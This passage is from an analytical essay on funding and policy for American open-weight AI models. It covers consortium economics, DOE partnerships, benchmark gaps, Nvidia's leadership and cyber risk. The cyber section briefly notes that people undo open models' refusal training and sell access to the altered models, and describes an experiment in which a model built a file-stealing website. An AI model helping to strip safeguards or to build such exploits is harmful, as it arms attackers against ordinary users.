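Even a small part of the commitments would be a lot of money by the memo's standards. AI Productivity puts them at $6 billion a year in 2027 and 2028, and 3% of that would rent 10,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. In its results for the spring of 2026, NVIDIA also announced a Nemotron Coalition to advance open models, but gave no dollar figure for it.

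### A letter with no money attached

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026). A later version from Microsoft (2026) lists more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Lambert's Interconnects AI.

The letter doesn't commit any of them to pay for anything. It asks policymakers to expand access to compute for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also defends distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs.

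The letter's requests are weaker than the memo's in two ways. The signatories want open weights but don't offer to publish their own training data. They also ask for wider access to computing but don't propose a lab, although many of them had the money to fund one together. The coordination problem Lambert described in 2025 therefore seems to have remained unsolved.

### The Department of Energy: data and expertise

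An executive order in November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. In the summer of 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the programme, added an effort to produce open-weight models for research. The effort's first partner was Arcee, which is building the model Genesis-Science-1. Reflection had already agreed in May to supply models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

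Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes how the work is divided. Arcee does the most expensive part, which is finding the computing power, preparing the data and training the model. DOE scientists provide scientific material, choose representative research tasks, design tests and check the results. Their help could be very valuable because records of failed simulations and half-finished analyses are hard to find on the public internet.

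In its launch announcement, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) asked other organisations to contribute open-weight models, scientific data and teams to adapt the models to particular fields. The programme's website also invites infrastructure providers to offer more computing. The department did not say how much money it would contribute. The memo had proposed that government help pay for a concentrated cluster, but in this programme the government supplies knowledge and asks private partners to provide the cluster.

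Arcee AI plans a model of about a trillion parameters. In *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), it promised to release the weights and a technical report by the end of 2026. It didn't promise to release all the training data, which could be difficult because contributors keep ownership of their material and decide how others may use it. A single contributor's restrictions could prevent a complete release.

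### Which models are fully open?

Olmo 3 is the only fully open model among the large models this spending produced. The table gives parameters in billions and includes DeepSeek V3 for comparison.

| Model | Total parameters | In use at a time | Training data released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | 32 | 32 | All |
| Trinity Large (Arcee) | 400 | 13 | No |
| Beam (Reflection) | 501 | 23 | No |
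| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 550 | 55 | Much of it |
| Genesis-Science-1 (Arcee and DOE), planned | About 1,000 | Not announced | No full release promised |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 | 37 | No |

None of these developers had released a fully open model at V3's scale by the start of December 2026. Nemotron 3 Ultra comes closest. It has 82% as many parameters as V3 and took more computation to train, so Nvidia could largely meet Lambert's July goal by publishing the rest of the data and the records of how it built the model.

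Olmo 3 has about a twentieth of DeepSeek V3's parameters, but it uses almost as many for each token, and its training took about half as many GPU-hours. To reach V3's size, Ai2 mainly has to switch from dense models to a large mixture of experts, which is harder to train efficiently across many GPUs.

Ai2 has started on that work. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, October 2026) describes open training software for mixture-of-experts models with up to trillions of parameters, and says the next generation of Olmo will rely on it. Ai2 hasn't yet released a model of that size. Its newest language models, described in *Introducing Olmicro* (Ai2, 30 November), are fully open but have at most 2.7 billion parameters.

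## 2026: training costs in the billions and a new plan for funding

In April 2026, Lambert predicted in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* that companies would eventually jointly fund a set of open models for use across industry. He called this the only stable long-term way to pay for open models near the frontier. He settled on the idea during a conversation with Percy Liang, the Stanford professor who leads the fully open Marin project and had backed the ATOM Project.

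### The case for sharing the cost

Lambert wrote that the cost of training a relevant model is rising from millions of dollars to billions because developers are scaling up every stage of the process, though he gave no calculation. A company that has spent that much can earn more by selling access to its best model than by giving it away. He therefore expected more companies to release small models that customers can adapt, and fewer to release fully open models near the frontier.

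He also saw weaknesses in the other possible suppliers. The cost of training at frontier scale had already begun to push nonprofits out. He thought the Chinese startups Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu would run into financial trouble if they kept giving away their strongest models. Nvidia was in the best position to help, but he said it might stop if its models started to compete with its biggest customers, if those customers built their own chips and cut into its profits, or if it decided to keep a very strong model for itself.

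Meanwhile, more companies are building their work on open models, and they will want to secure a supply. Few can afford to train a replacement alone. Lambert expected many to accept a tenth of the cost, or a fiftieth if the consortium works. In return they might get a say in matters such as model size, or early access so that they can build tools around the model. For an illustrative model costing $2 billion, the shares would be:

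$2 billion ÷ 10 members = $200 million each

$2 billion ÷ 50 members = $40 million each

Both shares are substantial. At 2025 prices, $200 million would rent the memo's entire cluster for more than a year. Even $40 million is twice what Arcee spent on Trinity Large and three smaller models combined. A company would join only if it needed a much better model than a firm like Arcee could build for it.

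The plan also has a free-rider problem. Suppose having the model would save a bank $60 million. If the other 49 members go ahead without the bank, it can download the finished weights for free and keep the full $60 million. If it joins, it pays the $40 million fee and keeps $20 million, plus the value of early access and influence. The bank therefore gains by joining only if those privileges are worth more than the fee, or if the project would collapse without it.

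The organisers could write a contract that takes effect only when all fifty companies have signed, so that nobody gains by waiting. But then any one company could block the project. The organisers could also keep the model private for longer, which would make membership more valuable but delay the benefit to everyone else.

Lambert wrote that his instinct was to say a consortium will fail, because training a model takes focus and a team has to fit every part of the work together around its own vision, while a consortium has to serve many users with different needs. He still thought economic pressure would make one inevitable, though only after years in which open model families come and go.

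Readers of Interconnects raised a related objection in the comments. One pointed out that companies can cooperate on Linux, the free operating system, because they share its core and compete on the products they build around it. The value of a frontier model lies in the part that would be shared, so an AI lab would have good reason to withhold its best methods. Another reader wrote that disputes over governance and intellectual property had ended every previous attempt, but didn't name any of those attempts.

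The Linux objection is strong against a consortium of AI labs but much weaker against one of banks, manufacturers and software companies, which mostly want a good model to build on and have few training secrets to protect. Lambert seems to have had such companies in mind. But they would have to hire almost everyone who builds the model, and a committee of fifty customers might struggle to agree on what to build.

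A third reader thought Lambert was right about the finances of the smaller Chinese startups but wrong about Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have more funding. As long as Alibaba gives away good models, few American companies will feel they need to spend $40 million on another one.

Governments can also organise this kind of project. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The Swiss project shows that a group can agree to full openness when the public supplies the computers, but companies paying $40 million each might be less willing to publish everything.

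### What the new price does to the 2025 figures

A $2 billion model would cost four to twenty times Lambert's July 2025 estimate of $100 million to $500 million. After $100 million for two years of salaries, the remaining $1.9 billion would cover renting about 37,000 H100s for two years at the November 2026 price of $2.95 per GPU-hour. That cluster would be nearly four times the size of the one in the memo.

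Lambert's July estimate can still be right despite the higher price, because it was for a different goal, a fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek V3. Such a model should get cheaper to train as methods improve, and Arcee's $20 million budget suggests that the July range still covers it comfortably. The memo called for "the best models in the world", and if Lambert is right about costs in 2026, 10,000 GPUs are no longer enough to train them.

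### Huang's resignation and return

On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive. Two days later, Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, called this a major setback for American open models. He wrote that Nvidia still had a financial reason to support them, since it didn't want to depend on a few huge customers that might design their own chips. But he saw open models as one of Huang's personal, founder-style bets and expected the money to "very likely dry up" while the company focused on its core business. He also valued Huang's willingness to use his influence when politicians threatened open models.

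The board reversed its decision within days and reinstated Huang as president, chief executive and director on 23 November. Nvidia is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. In *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, Nolan (2026) reports that some investors had shared the worry that Nvidia's support for the wider AI industry would weaken without him. Nvidia has since announced another open model, Nemotron 4 Super, for early 2027.

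Lambert's immediate fear has therefore passed, but his April reasons for doubting Nvidia's long-term support still apply because none depends on who runs the company. The episode showed how much of the American effort relied on one person. Lambert concluded that the only lasting solution was to "incubate a truly frontier open model player in the US".

That goal is closer to the memo than to the July essay. The goal is a lab at the frontier, with no stated requirement that it publish its training data.

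### Is the shortage money or talent?

In the same essay, Lambert said he agreed completely with Dylan Patel, the chief executive of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that talent was a core problem. When a podcast host wondered why nobody had spent a few billion dollars on a better open model than the Chinese ones, Patel replied, "It's not money, it's talent, man." He said most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest are spread across a hundred startups. He thought Moonshot's staff were about as skilled as those at the leading American labs and that the company mainly lacked computing power. He added that DeepMind, Meta and the developer of Grok had regularly fallen behind Chinese labs despite spending more.

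The ATOM memo treated compute and talent as enough to build a leading model. Patel's objection doesn't contradict that, but it suggests that compute, the memo's main focus, is the easier of the two to obtain. Lambert specified the number of GPUs and argued about who should buy them, but he said much less about how a new lab would persuade a few hundred people with scarce skills to join.

Reflection AI fits Patel's account, since it had billions of dollars and its first model still didn't come close to the best Chinese one. Arcee's small team did well with much less money, but it was following published methods, which is easier than overtaking the people who published them.

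Amazon is harder to reconcile with Patel's remark. It was not on his list of top employers, and it shut its lab for artificial general intelligence in July 2026. Yet in December, within weeks of the remark, it released Ergo, which came fairly close to the leading open models. Amazon does have enormous resources, though, which a new nonprofit would not.

Hiring talented researchers also depends partly on money. If a lab of 100 people had to pay $5 million a year each instead of $500,000, salaries alone would come to $1 billion over two years, nearly three times the cost of renting 10,000 GPUs for the same period at $2 an hour each. Pay at that level would attract many researchers, but some would still prefer a lab with more chips and more strong colleagues. Lambert similarly wrote that billions of dollars, solid people and "good vibes" may not be enough.

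### How far behind are the American models?

Amazon's Ergo scores about 38 on the fifth version of the Artificial Analysis index. Lambert puts it a few points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, while FutureSearch puts it about eight points below. Ergo has roughly a trillion parameters and Kimi has about three trillion, so Amazon came fairly close with a much smaller model.

Lambert called Inkling 2 Small, which the startup Thinking Machines released in November, the leading American open-weight model before Ergo. He evidently rated it above Meta's open models, including those in the Muse family. He placed it around the level of the Chinese model GLM 5.3, which he thought might score in the low 30s.

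Lambert also measures the gap in time, by looking up when a closed model first passed an open model's score. Ergo is six months behind the closed frontier, according to the podcast transcript on radio.dk. Chinese open models have usually been four to six months behind and American ones eight to nine, so Ergo is the first American model in the Chinese range. Lambert said this could be a very big change.

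However, one release is weak evidence of a trend. In October Lambert expected the next GLM or Kimi model within two or three months, and either could widen the gap again. The timeline of important open-weight models in his Harvard lecture that month listed only Chinese models for 2026.

The result also depends on the test. In September, Mozilla reported that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on an earlier version of the same index. The new version gives more weight to difficult work that closed models do better, and eight closed models scored above Kimi on it. Lambert thought the old index overstated how good open models were. He also thinks the new one is a poor guide to where open models are most useful, because companies often want a cheaper model they can adapt to a repetitive task.

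The memo's best outcome also included permissive licences, but Amazon released Ergo under a revenue-sharing licence with an acceptable use policy. Florian Brand, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, called the spread of such licences "two steps backwards" and doubted that Amazon would earn enough from Ergo's licence to justify the legal trouble. Thinking Machines and Nvidia use much more open licences. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

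### Could an open frontier model help attackers?

A stronger American open model would also be available to criminals. A company that serves a closed model can monitor how people use it, ban accounts and withdraw the model. It can't do any of these things once it has published the weights, because people have their own copies. They can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and by October 2026 some companies were selling access to open models altered in this way.

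The debate intensified in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model very good at finding security holes in software. Lambert collected several reactions in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, an October post that radio.dk reproduces. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic warned that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and that the consequences "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos", since attackers would have previously unknown ways into nearly all the world's software.

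None of them was discussing Lambert's lab, but releasing a model as capable as Mythos would give it to the people they were worried about.

Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had been released in April. His evidence was GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that he thought had matched Mythos. More than a month after GLM 5.3's release, he saw little public sign of serious new harm. He also thought technology companies would use open models to find and fix security holes faster than attackers, who mostly have fewer resources, would use them to break in.

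A month is a short test, and successful spying goes unnoticed. Lambert acknowledged that America's adversaries had probably used such models to steal information quietly. He also described an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM 5.3 to build a website that let an attacker copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He pointed out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, but that is not very reassuring, since criminals often lure people to malicious websites.

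By the end of the post, Lambert was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word, and said he was nervous about his prediction and not a cybersecurity expert. Two weeks later, he wrote that a major hack using a popular Chinese open-weight model was "a matter of when, not if". He now thinks the harm is coming but society can manage it, which is harder to defend than his original claim.

His better argument is that if governments suppressed open models, the resulting concentration of power, loss of safety research and damage to innovation would be far harder to undo. Damage from a ban is less permanent than damage from published weights, because a government can repeal a ban but nobody can recall the weights. Still, after a repeal, developers that had closed their open-model teams might not rebuild them, and a few companies would have had several more years to entrench themselves.

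The point about safety research applies only to fully open models. Lambert noted in April that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what the numbers inside a model do, are among the heaviest users of Olmo. They can connect what they find to the data Ai2 trained it on. But Olmo 3 has only 32 billion parameters, so their use of it is better evidence for full openness than for releasing a frontier model. A larger fully open model would help them study behaviour that appears only at greater scale.

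The July essay offers a reasonable compromise, though Lambert didn't propose it for this purpose. If a fully open model came out two years after closed models of the same strength, defenders would have those two years to fix the security holes such models can find. The memo's plan to release the best models in the world would remove that delay.

Mozilla reported that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. Lambert, who had warned of a crisis that summer in *6 months to live for open models*, thinks a single cyberattack using a Chinese model could lead the government to cut off access to Chinese models. That would leave many American companies suddenly needing a domestic replacement, and it could also lead to rules that restrict American open models.

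### Trillium Labs

Lambert is now executive director of his own nonprofit, Trillium Labs, which Interconnects describes as "working to build the open science of frontier AI". Interconnects also discloses that Arcee AI and Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made training data, have paid him as an adviser since June 2026. He says he invests only in index funds.

His role at Arcee matters because more public or corporate money for American open models could easily go to the company, which is already building one with the Department of Energy. He praised Arcee in the April essay before he took the job, but the connection is relevant to what he writes about the company or about funding now.

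Lambert's specialty is post-training, which uses example answers, human preferences and automatically checked problems to make a newly trained base model useful. In a November 2026 talk at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, he said that post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for groups without large resources, much as pretraining did around the start of 2023. He thought a lot of funding and commitment could solve this. He also saw many neglected ideas in open research that could matter in five years or more, and a small lab can work on some of them without a huge cluster.

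This is a sensible project for someone who believes that nonprofits can no longer afford frontier-scale training, but it is far from the lab he proposed. The lab in the memo would have had at least fifty staff, while Trillium Labs listed one team member on its Hugging Face page in May 2026. Post-training also requires a base model. Trillium could use Arcee's or Nvidia's for large experiments, but it would not have all the data they were trained on. Ai2's Olmo comes with all its data but is much smaller.
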